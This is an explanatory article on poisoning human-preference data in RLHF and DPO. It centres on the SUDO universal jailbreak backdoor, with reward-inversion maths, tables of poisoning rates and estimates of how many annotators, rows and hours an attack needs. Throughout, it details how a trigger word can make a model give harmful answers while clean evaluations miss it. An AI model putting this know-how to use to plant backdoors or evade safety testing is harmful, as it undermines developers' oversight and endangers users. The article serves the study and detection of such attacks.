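# Can a few malicious annotators implant behaviour that a safety evaluation misses?

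## How do annotators' choices become a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Annotators, usually contractors or crowdworkers, read two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to train the original model. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which people recognise far more easily than they can define. It also gives every annotator some influence over the finished model. In data poisoning, a contributor deliberately abuses such influence by altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

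In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an attack by a malicious annotator. The annotator's job is to write prompts that might draw harmful answers out of a model, and to mark the safer of two responses. He asks for help with various crimes, ends each request with the word "SUDO", and marks the response that helps as the better one. His colleagues label their own prompts honestly. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get a harmful answer from a model that otherwise refuses. Several rounds of training lie between the annotator's choices and that answer, and the effect of those choices could disappear in any of them.

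### From a click to a score

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and answers questions unreliably. Developers therefore usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For this stage, hired annotators wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

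The developer next collects comparisons, the rows of preference data that each contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic procedure that most later poisoning experiments copy. A crowdworker chats with a model, sees two possible replies at each turn and picks one to continue with, so a typical conversation yields about four comparisons. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply. For the harmlessness task, the developer therefore had to treat the picked reply as the rejected one, and a saboteur would pick the refusal. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker felt. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences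 and weighted the rest equally, so a malicious choice that was kept would count as much as a careful one.

OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the comparisons in each ranking during training, so a long ranking carried no more weight than a short one.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. It takes the probability that people choose one response over another to depend only on the difference between the two scores:

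$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\phi$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability: equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the pairwise loss

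$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.

The loss suggests why a few false rows might matter. If a reward model already scores a refusal two points above a harmful answer, the loss is 0.13 on an honest row and 2.13 on a row with the labels swapped. Each row's push on the score gap equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The push is 0.12 for the honest row and 0.88 for the swapped row, about seven times as hard. Among ordinary prompts, many honest rows about similar requests would still outweigh the false one. But if every false row contains the same odd word, the two kinds of row no longer conflict. The model can use that word like any other feature of a prompt, so one set of weights can keep the usual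 ranking for ordinary prompts and reverse it wherever the word occurs, which lowers the loss on both kinds of row.

### From a score to an answer

The reward model never talks to users. Its job is to grade the chat model during the last stage, for which classic RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model in limited steps. The chat model receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score for it. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

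$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$D_{\text{RL}}$ is the set of prompts for this stage, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chat model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The first term rewards high scores. The second penalises drift. It grows as the new model makes its responses more probable than the starting model did, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added a further term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, so that it would keep its other skills.

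With a larger $\beta$, the penalty holds a poisoned model closer to its harmless starting point, but developers have set $\beta$ very low. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the model's reward by less than a tenth of a point. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Two other features of PPO matter more to an attacker. First, the chat model itself writes the responses at this stage, so PPO cannot reward a harmful response until the model happens to write one. Second, the trigger word must appear in the prompts, or there will be no triggered response to score. Rando and Tramèr therefore make what they call a crucial assumption, that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. Anthropic's 2022 procedure fits this assumption only in part. Bai and colleagues reused about 137,000 prompts from their comparisons but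 mixed them with 369,000 that a language model had generated. Annotators' prompts thus made up about 27% of the total, and a trigger in 5% of those would appear in just over 1% of all prompts, unless the prompt generator had copied it. The assumption did not hold for OpenAI's InstructGPT, because its 31,000 PPO prompts all came from customers. A trigger word that an annotator had put in his own prompts would have reached the reward model but would not have passed from there to the chat model.

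### The route without a reward model

Many developers now tune on comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The ideal model's probabilities are the starting model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If a harmful response scores half a point higher than a refusal, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds against that refusal rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. PPO only approaches this optimum, by trial and error, but the formula shows how much a small error in the scores could change the model's behaviour.

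Rafailov and colleagues then solved the equation for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the awkward term in $Z(x)$ cancels, and the chat model can take the reward model's place in the pairwise loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

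Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or new responses to grade. Each step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The updates are largest for pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the annotator's label.

DPO removes both of the obstacles that an attacker faces in PPO. The developer does not have to reuse any prompts, because the chat model trains directly on the comparison, including the trigger. The model also does not have to produce a harmful response by chance, because it is trained to imitate the one that the annotator marked as better. Success is still not guaranteed. In one experiment with a tenth of the preference pairs poisoned, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reported that the preference the models learned through DPO carried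 over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The hidden behaviour in the SUDO case is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of symbols or a subject of conversation. The poisoning rate is the share of training comparisons that the attacker has altered. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks under DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using Anthropic's public harmlessness data. The dataset has 42,537 comparisons, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means about 212 altered comparisons. They distinguish backdoors from plain label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected responses but leaves the prompts unchanged. Plain flipping pushes the model towards harm on every prompt,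 so an ordinary test could detect it.

A backdoor also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that a finished model ignores its safety training. Jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that the developer left in by accident. People find these weaknesses after training, by hand or with automated search, and a tester who searches in the same way may find them too. A backdoor's trigger works only because someone trained the model to respond to it. When Rando and Tramèr added "SUDO" to the prompts of a model trained on clean data, its answers became no more harmful. A tester has no particular reason to type that word.

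The threat model, or what the attacker is assumed to control, follows from the pipeline. Rando and Tramèr assume one or a few malicious annotators in a process like Anthropic's. Each can write any prompt and choose between the model's two responses. Annotators do not write the responses, so if the model refuses both times, they have no harmful response to choose. They take no part in PPO, where the chat model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels for malice. In their simulation, they appended the trigger to existing conversations and swapped the labels, so the responses came from models that had never seen the trigger. For simplicity, they also left the poisoned rows in the supervised fine-tuning data, but they state that the attack works without this.

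Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this kind of universal backdoor is less practical than other attacks because it needs annotators who can add text to prompts. The objection applies where annotators only judge replies to prompts that come from elsewhere, but in Anthropic's procedure the same person wrote the prompt and judged the replies. Pathmanathan and colleagues' own more efficient attacks use a model trained on the clean data to pick the most influential rows to poison, and an annotator would rarely have access to such a model.

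Within these limits, the attacker has two aims. He wants the model to behave harmfully whenever the trigger is present, on every kind of request, including kinds he never labelled. He also wants it to behave normally otherwise, because a model that misbehaved on ordinary prompts would fail its tests and never be released. The second aim makes preference poisoning a problem for evaluation. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns of models that produce harmful output while appearing to work as they should.

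### Do people still make the comparisons?

Much of this description dates from 2022, and post-training, the work that follows a model's first training on text, no longer relies only on human choices. Other models now do some of the judging. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced AI feedback for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness, so a malicious annotator would have to work through the helpfulness data. For mathematics and programming, developers can also base rewards on automatic checks, such as running code against tests. No such check exists for whether a model should have refused a request, so that feedback still has to come from human or AI judgement.

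Developers' own documents show that people still help train models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers both parts of the SUDO annotator's job. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that an earlier Anthropic model was trained with a mixture of human and AI feedback. Google's July 2026 summary of Gemini's training content lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. These sources show that human feedback is used, but not how much of it there is or whether a model's refusals depend on it or on AI feedback. Both would affect how much influence a few annotators could have.

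The procedure has also spread beyond the laboratories. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how business customers can tune Gemini on their own comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. The customer chooses the annotators and presumably must also check them.

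## How much of the data can a few annotators control?

Experimenters report poisoning rates and not numbers of people, because they edit a finished dataset and employ no annotators. Rando and Tramèr found that 0.5% was enough to disrupt a reward model, while the backdoor needed about 5% to reach the finished chat model. In Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness comparisons, that is the difference between 212 rows and about 2,127. How many people that takes depends on how much of the dataset each of them labels and how much of his own work he falsifies. If malicious annotator $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of all the comparisons and poisons a fraction $f_i$ of his own, the poisoning rate is

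$$p = \sum_i s_i f_i$$

where the sum runs over the malicious annotators only.

Suppose that 70 people had each produced an equal share of the harmlessness data, or about 608 rows. The number 70 comes from a different project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which hired "over 70" crowdworkers to judge a language model's answers to harmful questions. One annotator could poison 0.5% of the data by poisoning 35% of his rows, and at most 1.4% by poisoning all of them. Poisoning 5% of the data would take four annotators, each poisoning about 87% of their rows.

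Producing the poisoned rows would take little work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the conversations behind its harmlessness comparisons. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They did conversations in sets of five, could finish at least two sets an hour, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 a set. At about four comparisons per conversation, one person could produce 212 poisoned rows in a little over five hours and earn $80 to $100 from the developer. The 2,127 rows would take about 53 hours, which four people could split into less than two working days each.

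### Unequal workloads

Real annotators do not divide the work equally. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 workers, but about 50 of them produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks. These 50 averaged 1.6% of the attacks each, slightly more than a member of the imaginary team of 70, while the other 274 averaged less than 0.1%. If the comparisons followed the same pattern, one busy worker could reach 0.5% by poisoning just under a third of their rows, whereas seven of the occasional workers would have to poison nearly all of theirs. The two datasets don't match exactly, because the attacks targeted several kinds of model and the harmlessness comparisons came from attacks on only one of them.

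Bai and colleagues report that their data as a whole was even more concentrated, with roughly 20 crowdworkers producing about 80% of it. Anthropic then drew up a list of about 30 "select" workers, who regularly received its high-priority tasks. But the 20-worker figure covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness data, and the task of provoking the model went mainly to a wider pool of workers outside the list. The count of 50 is therefore probably the better guide to the harmlessness data.

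OpenAI had the most concentrated of these workforces. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answered questions using a web browser, and 56 contractors provided its training data. The top five did around half of the work, an average of about 10% each. A contractor with a 10% share could poison 5% of the data alone by corrupting every second example they produced.

The table applies the formula to each group, taking the average workload within it.

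| Workforce | Average share per person | To poison 0.5% | To poison 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 equally busy annotators (imaginary) | 1.4% | 1 person, 35% of his rows | 4 people, 87% of their rows |
| Busiest 50 of 324 (Ganguli and colleagues) | 1.6% | 1 person, 31% | 4 people, 78% |
| The other 274 (Ganguli and colleagues) | 0.07% | 7 people, 98% | 69 people, 99% |
| Busiest 20 or so (Bai and colleagues) | 4% | 1 person, 12.5% | 2 people, 62.5% |
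| Busiest 5 of 56 (*WebGPT*) | 10% | 1 person, 5% | 1 person, 50% |

A worker also has some control over his share of the data. Bai and colleagues hired about half of their select workers through Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half through Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, because they took on more tasks and had reason to hurry. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers got through more conversations by reusing one sentence and changing a word or two each time. An attacker could become one of the busiest workers by taking on more tasks, but his conversations would then be among those the developer was most likely to read.

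These figures on concentration date from 2021 and 2022, and annotation has since become a large business. Surge AI, the vendor that supplied 46 of the 56 *WebGPT* contractors, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But a few annotators' influence depends on how many people work on the comparisons that teach a model when to refuse, and even at a large vendor that could still be a small team.

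### Labels, prompts and responses

Controlling a large share of the rows is not enough to plant a secret phrase, because the phrase has to appear in the prompts. The *BeaverTails* annotators could not put one there, since Ji and colleagues took the prompts from existing collections, including Anthropic's red-team data. A language model wrote the responses, and the annotators sorted them into categories of harm and ranked them. For *WebGPT*, people compared answers to questions that nearly all came from a public dataset. The contractors with the largest shares in the table therefore could not have planted a phrase through their comparisons.

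Someone who controls only labels can flip them at random or choose carefully which ones to flip, and both options are poor. Random flipping takes far more data. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, flipping a random 50% of the rows had about the same effect as flipping a carefully selected 25%. In the team of 70, even 25% would require 18 people to falsify every label they gave.

The attacker's other option is to use a trigger that already occurs in the prompts, such as a particular subject, and swap the labels whenever it comes up. If the developer assigns prompts at random, one malicious annotator among 70 sees only about one in 70 of the prompts on that subject. Honest annotators label the rest, so the reward model gets about 69 honest labels for every false one. A secret phrase avoids this problem because it appears only in the attacker's own prompts, which is the main reason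 why writing prompts is so much more useful to him than judging responses.

Anthropic's workers had that power, and they chose their own subjects within loose instructions. A worker could therefore also come close to monopolising an unusual subject without any secret phrase. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in their data that asked for harmful code, even though the models' training had included Python, so the first worker to make such requests would have been the only one writing about that subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues' objection to universal backdoors thus applies to *BeaverTails* but not to Anthropic's procedure.

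An annotator who writes prompts can choose a harmful response only if the model produces one. Ganguli and colleagues' workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. If annotators could poison only that fraction of their rows, one member of the team of 70 could still just poison 0.5% of the data, but poisoning 5% would take ten people instead of four. This limit is probably too strict, because the workers rated whole conversations, and a conversation rated unsuccessful may still contain a pair in which one reply is worse than the other. Rando and Tramèr also swapped labels on randomly chosen rows in most of their experiments, so their poisoned data included many pairs with no very harmful response.

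Rando and Tramèr mention that a developer could separate the two powers simply by having one annotator write each prompt and another rank the responses. If four conspirators worked in a team of 70 and the developer assigned the second annotator at random, only 3 in 69 of the conspirators' prompts, or about 4%, would reach a fellow conspirator. Honest annotators would judge the rest, and their labels would train the reward model to rank responses normally even when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr say Bai and colleagues did not try this because they got good results with a single annotator for each prompt.

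Some annotators can also write responses, so they don't have to wait for the model to misbehave. Late in Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues let the Upwork workers edit one of the model's two replies. The system recorded the edited reply as chosen and the original as rejected, on the assumption that the edit was an improvement. A saboteur could have written a bad answer and had it recorded as the better one without any further judgement. The opportunity was small, because edits affected less than 10% of a batch of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Contractors who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have similar access at an earlier stage of training, and those who worked on *WebGPT* provided 6,209 such demonstrations.

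### Votes from ordinary users

Many chat services let users mark an answer as good or bad. A user who does this both writes the prompt and supplies the label, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but nobody has hired or vetted him. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Hypnosis* that developers periodically update their models with this kind of feedback, and they tested whether one user could abuse it. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary preference data. Most of the tests used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from good-or-bad votes on single answers instead of pairs.

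With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The attack also made the model write insecure code. When asked openly for a program, it used the attacker's unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions.

False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model reverted to what it had learned before, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. When Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. With DPO, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. This is clearly weaker than the KTO result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They tested only small open models and could not assess the safeguards of commercial ones.

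The experiments also did not plant a secret phrase or make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The insecure code appeared in answers to ordinary programming requests, where a tester who looked for it could find it. The attacker's access and a finding about quantity do carry over to the annotator's case. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. When 10,000 ordinary examples diluted the poison to about 1%, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel a consistent false signal because it mostly concerns other matters.

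If the same holds for secret phrases, percentages understate what one annotator can do in a large project. Rando and Tramèr used the same dataset throughout, as did Pathmanathan and colleagues. In that dataset 212 rows are always 0.5%, so their main results cannot separate the effect of the number of rows from the effect of the percentage. The larger release of *BeaverTails* has 361,903 comparisons for harmlessness. If seventy people shared that work equally, each would label about 5,170 comparisons. That is only 1.4% of the data, but more than twice the 2,127 rows that make up 5% of Anthropic's dataset.

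## How does a secret trigger invert a reward model, and do its own tests show it?

An annotator's false rows reach the reward model before they reach the chat model, and the attacker needs them to cause a reward inversion there. The harmful response must score higher when the trigger is in the prompt, and the harmless one must score higher when it is not. Rando and Tramèr express this as two inequalities, which have to hold for the same prompt and the same two responses:

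$$r_\phi(x,\, y_{\text{harmless}}) > r_\phi(x,\, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

$$r_\phi(x + \text{trigger},\, y_{\text{harmless}}) < r_\phi(x + \text{trigger},\, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

An ordinary test of a reward model checks only the upper inequality. It measures clean accuracy, which is the share of comparisons outside the training data where the model scores the harmless response higher. Triggered accuracy is the same share when the trigger is added to every prompt. Random guessing would score 50% on either measure, so a triggered accuracy well below 50% means that the trigger has reversed the ranking, not just made it random.

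### Why a few rows can be enough

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how both inequalities can hold at once. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be

$$r = -a\,h + b\,t\,h$$

A harmless response scores 0. A harmful one scores $-a$ on an ordinary prompt and $b-a$ on a triggered one. If $b$ exceeds $a$, the harmful response ranks higher on triggered prompts. Accuracy on ordinary prompts depends only on $a$.

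The trigger can lower the loss only by changing how much harm counts. It does this through the term $b\,t\,h$, which statisticians call an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on another. A separate term $c\,t$, which would reward the trigger itself, would not lower the loss. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both would get the bonus $c$, and it would cancel when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other.

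Now suppose that a share $p$ of the comparisons carries the trigger and a false label, and that the rest are honest and free of the trigger. The pairwise loss becomes

$$L(a,b) = -(1-p)\log\sigma(a) \;-\; p\,\log\sigma(b-a)$$

and training pushes the two numbers in these directions:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p\,\big[1-\sigma(b-a)\big] \qquad\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-p)\,\big[1-\sigma(a)\big] - p\,\big[1-\sigma(b-a)\big]$$

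Training always pushes $b$ up, because only an honest row containing the trigger could push it down, and there are none. Honest and false rows push $a$ in opposite directions, but at low poisoning rates the honest rows push much harder. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so the model already ranks harm correctly and ignores the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the honest rows push $a$ up with a force of about 0.12, and the false rows push it down with a force of 0.0044. At 10%, the forces are nearly equal, at 0.107 and 0.088, but the false rows' force shrinks as $b$ grows. By the time $b$ reaches 4, it has dropped to 0.012, because the model then fits the false labels and has little left to correct.

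The poisoning rate still matters, because the push on $b$ is proportional to $p$ and training stops after a limited number of passes through the data. With few poisoned rows, $b$ may end up only slightly above $a$, or still below it. The toy model is also given the feature $t$, whereas a real network has to learn to detect the trigger word in the text. Finding out how many poisoned rows that takes requires experiments.

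### The SUDO reward models

Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned each on example conversations and added a final layer that outputs a score. They poisoned randomly chosen rows at six rates and tested every model on the same roughly 2,200 comparisons, with and without "SUDO" at the end of the prompt.

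| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean accuracy | 7B, triggered accuracy | 13B, clean accuracy | 13B, triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

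These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the introduction, the fall at 0.5% is from 75% to 44%, about the average of the two model sizes. One passage misprints the lowest rate as 0.05%, but the 212 rows it mentions are 0.5% of the dataset.

With 212 poisoned rows, the 7B model scored the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered comparisons, up from 26.7% without poisoning, so the trigger only partly inverted its preferences. Accuracy on triggered comparisons fell until the poisoning rate reached about 5%, then almost stopped falling, at 27 or 28%.

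Accuracy here means agreement with the original annotators. Even the unpoisoned 7B model agreed with them only 73% of the time, which Rando and Tramèr consider a strong result for such a difficult task. If a trigger exactly reversed every ranking of a model with 74% clean accuracy, triggered accuracy would be 26%, not zero. The models with 5% and 10% poisoning came close to that figure, so their inversion was nearly complete.

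Rando and Tramèr also plotted each test comparison's margin (the harmless response's score minus the harmful one's) with the trigger against its margin without it. In the unpoisoned models the two rose together, as they should if the trigger has no effect. As the poisoning rate increased, the relationship became negative, then more strongly negative. The comparisons that most favoured the harmless response without the trigger now most favoured the harmful response with it. The toy model behaves in the same way if $h$ measures the degree of harm. Each margin with the trigger is then $(1 - b/a)$ times the margin without it, a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as $b$ approaches $a$ and reaches $-1$ at $b = 2a$. The size of the margins matters for the next stage of training because PPO uses the scores themselves, not just their order.

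The larger model offered no protection. Its ranking was slightly less inverted than the 7B model's at 0.5% and much more inverted at 3%, and above 3% the two hardly differed. Rando and Tramèr report one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few points between neighbouring entries may be due to chance.

A malicious annotator also gains little by choosing which comparisons to poison instead of poisoning whichever ones he is given. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the comparisons with the largest difference in harm, as measured by a clean reward model. This did worse than random choice at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with a triggered accuracy of 49.1%, and better at 3%, with 29.0%. They also tried poisoning only conversations about one harmful topic, such as murder. Triggered accuracy was 54.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is not an inversion, but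 36.3% at 1%. They say they used the same test comparisons for all their models, so the inversion must have spread well beyond the poisoned topic.

The choice of trigger mattered just as little. Rando and Tramèr repeated the 7B experiment with six other triggers, including a dollar sign, a row of question marks, a meaningless string of characters and a phrase that openly asked for harm. Clean and triggered accuracy changed in much the same way with all of them.

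### What the developer's own test would show

Nothing in the clean columns of the table would worry a developer. All six poisoned 7B models scored higher than the unpoisoned one, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Five of the six poisoned 13B models scored lower, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A test on 2,200 comparisons can't resolve differences of this size. At an accuracy of 74%, the 95% margin of sampling error is

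$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{2200}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points either way. Two models that answer the same test comparisons can be told apart a little more finely, provided that they agree on most of them. But the other model would have to be a clean reference model, one trained in the same way on unpoisoned data, and a developer who had unpoisoned data would have used it. A much larger test would not help either if the toy model is right, because there would be no loss of clean accuracy to find.

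A developer's real test might be worse at exposing the poisoning than Rando and Tramèr's clean test, which had no false labels. If the developer tests on a random sample of the annotators' comparisons, and 5% of the whole collection is poisoned, then about 5% of the test is poisoned too, and in those comparisons the harmful response counts as correct. The 7B model with 5% poisoning would match 74.4% of the ordinary labels and 71.8% of the false ones, or 74.3% overall. The unpoisoned 7B model would match 73.1% of the ordinary labels and 26.7% of the false ones, or 70.8% overall, so the test would score the poisoned model 3.5 points higher.

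Anyone who knows the trigger can expose the inversion in minutes. The tester scores a set of comparisons, adds the trigger to the prompts, and scores them again. The poisoned model's scores on the ordinary prompts serve as the baseline, so the tester doesn't need a clean reference model. The test can also be small. On 50 comparisons, the 7B model with only 0.5% poisoning would rank about 37 correctly without the trigger and about 21 with it. The tester could even do without correct labels, since a word that reverses most of a model's rankings is suspicious regardless of which response is harmless.

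*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this on one of Rando and Tramèr's own models, the 7B version with 10% poisoning. It took comparisons that the model had ranked correctly, added the one-word trigger to the end of the prompt, and confirmed that this systematically reversed the ranking. In one factual example, which asked which American state produces the most peaches, the model scored California higher without the trigger and Georgia higher with it. The poisoned rows had all concerned harmlessness, so the trigger may affect more than the single feature $h$ in the toy model. However, a reward model trained only to judge harm is an unreliable judge of facts even without a trigger.

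A reversed ranking alone does not prove that a reward model was poisoned. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reversed rankings in models with no known backdoor, either by rewording the responses without changing their meaning or by adding a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. These edits changed the responses, and the rewording had to be worked out separately for each comparison. A backdoor needs only one fixed string in the prompt, which should not affect an unpoisoned model's ranking. In Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned models, "SUDO" changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

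### Other triggers and other reward models

In the toy model, the attack works because no honest row contains the trigger. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite case, using a trigger that is common in honest prompts, the word "How" in a question. The experiment used a separate public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and a 7B reward model built from the first LLaMA. The goal was longer answers, not harmful ones, so the researchers swapped labels in rows where the annotator had preferred the shorter response. They changed 5% of the rows this way and added no text.

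The reward model's safety accuracy on "How" questions fell from 71.0% to 62.7% when Wang and colleagues picked at random from the suitable rows, and to 60.2% when they selected rows more carefully. On other questions it stayed at about 70%. The drop in safety was a side effect, but it was still far from an inversion. Judging from how their averages combine, about a fifth of the test comparisons were "How" questions. If the same was true of the training data, only about one in four "How" rows carried a false label. The preference for shorter answers did reverse on "How" questions, where the longer response scored higher in 32.9% of comparisons before the poisoning and 64.8% after it. On other questions the figure barely moved.

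Such a trigger is easier to detect than a secret string like "SUDO". The drop on "How" questions would lower overall safety accuracy by a little under two points, which a developer could easily miss, but anyone who broke down the results by type of question would find it without knowing the trigger. The same breakdown would not reveal "SUDO", because no questions in the ordinary test contain it.

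The inversion is also harder to achieve than a backdoor whose trigger sits in one of the responses. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) placed a fixed word or sentence in front of one response in 1% of the training rows and labelled that response as preferred. Because only one of the two responses contains the trigger, a simple bonus for it doesn't cancel when they are compared, and the model doesn't have to learn an interaction. In tests on four datasets, adding the trigger to the worse response put it ahead in 82 to 91% of comparisons. At the same poisoning rate, "SUDO" put the harmful response ahead in about 58%. The datasets differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is in the direction the toy model predicts. An annotator could mount this attack only if allowed to edit the responses as well as choose between them.

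Average clean accuracy in these experiments fell from 75.3% to 74.6% or 75.2% for a 7B model, depending on the trigger, and from 70.2% to 68.1% for a 0.1B version of GPT-2. A developer could measure the small model's drop of about two points only by comparing it with a clean reference model. Shen and colleagues doubted that the attack was realistic, since most institutions select and guard their training data carefully.

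Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used no trigger. They added comparisons whose preferred response mentioned a particular company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. These made up 1% to 5% of the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the unpoisoned reward model scored such a response above the one people had preferred in 22% of comparisons, and the poisoned models did so in 88%. Clean accuracy was 71.8% both before and after poisoning, and on a second dataset, drawn from Reddit, it went from 72.6% to 72.7%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that a reward model's evaluation scores would not readily reveal the attack. Their attacker writes whole responses and so has more power than the SUDO annotator, but testing on clean data can miss both attacks.

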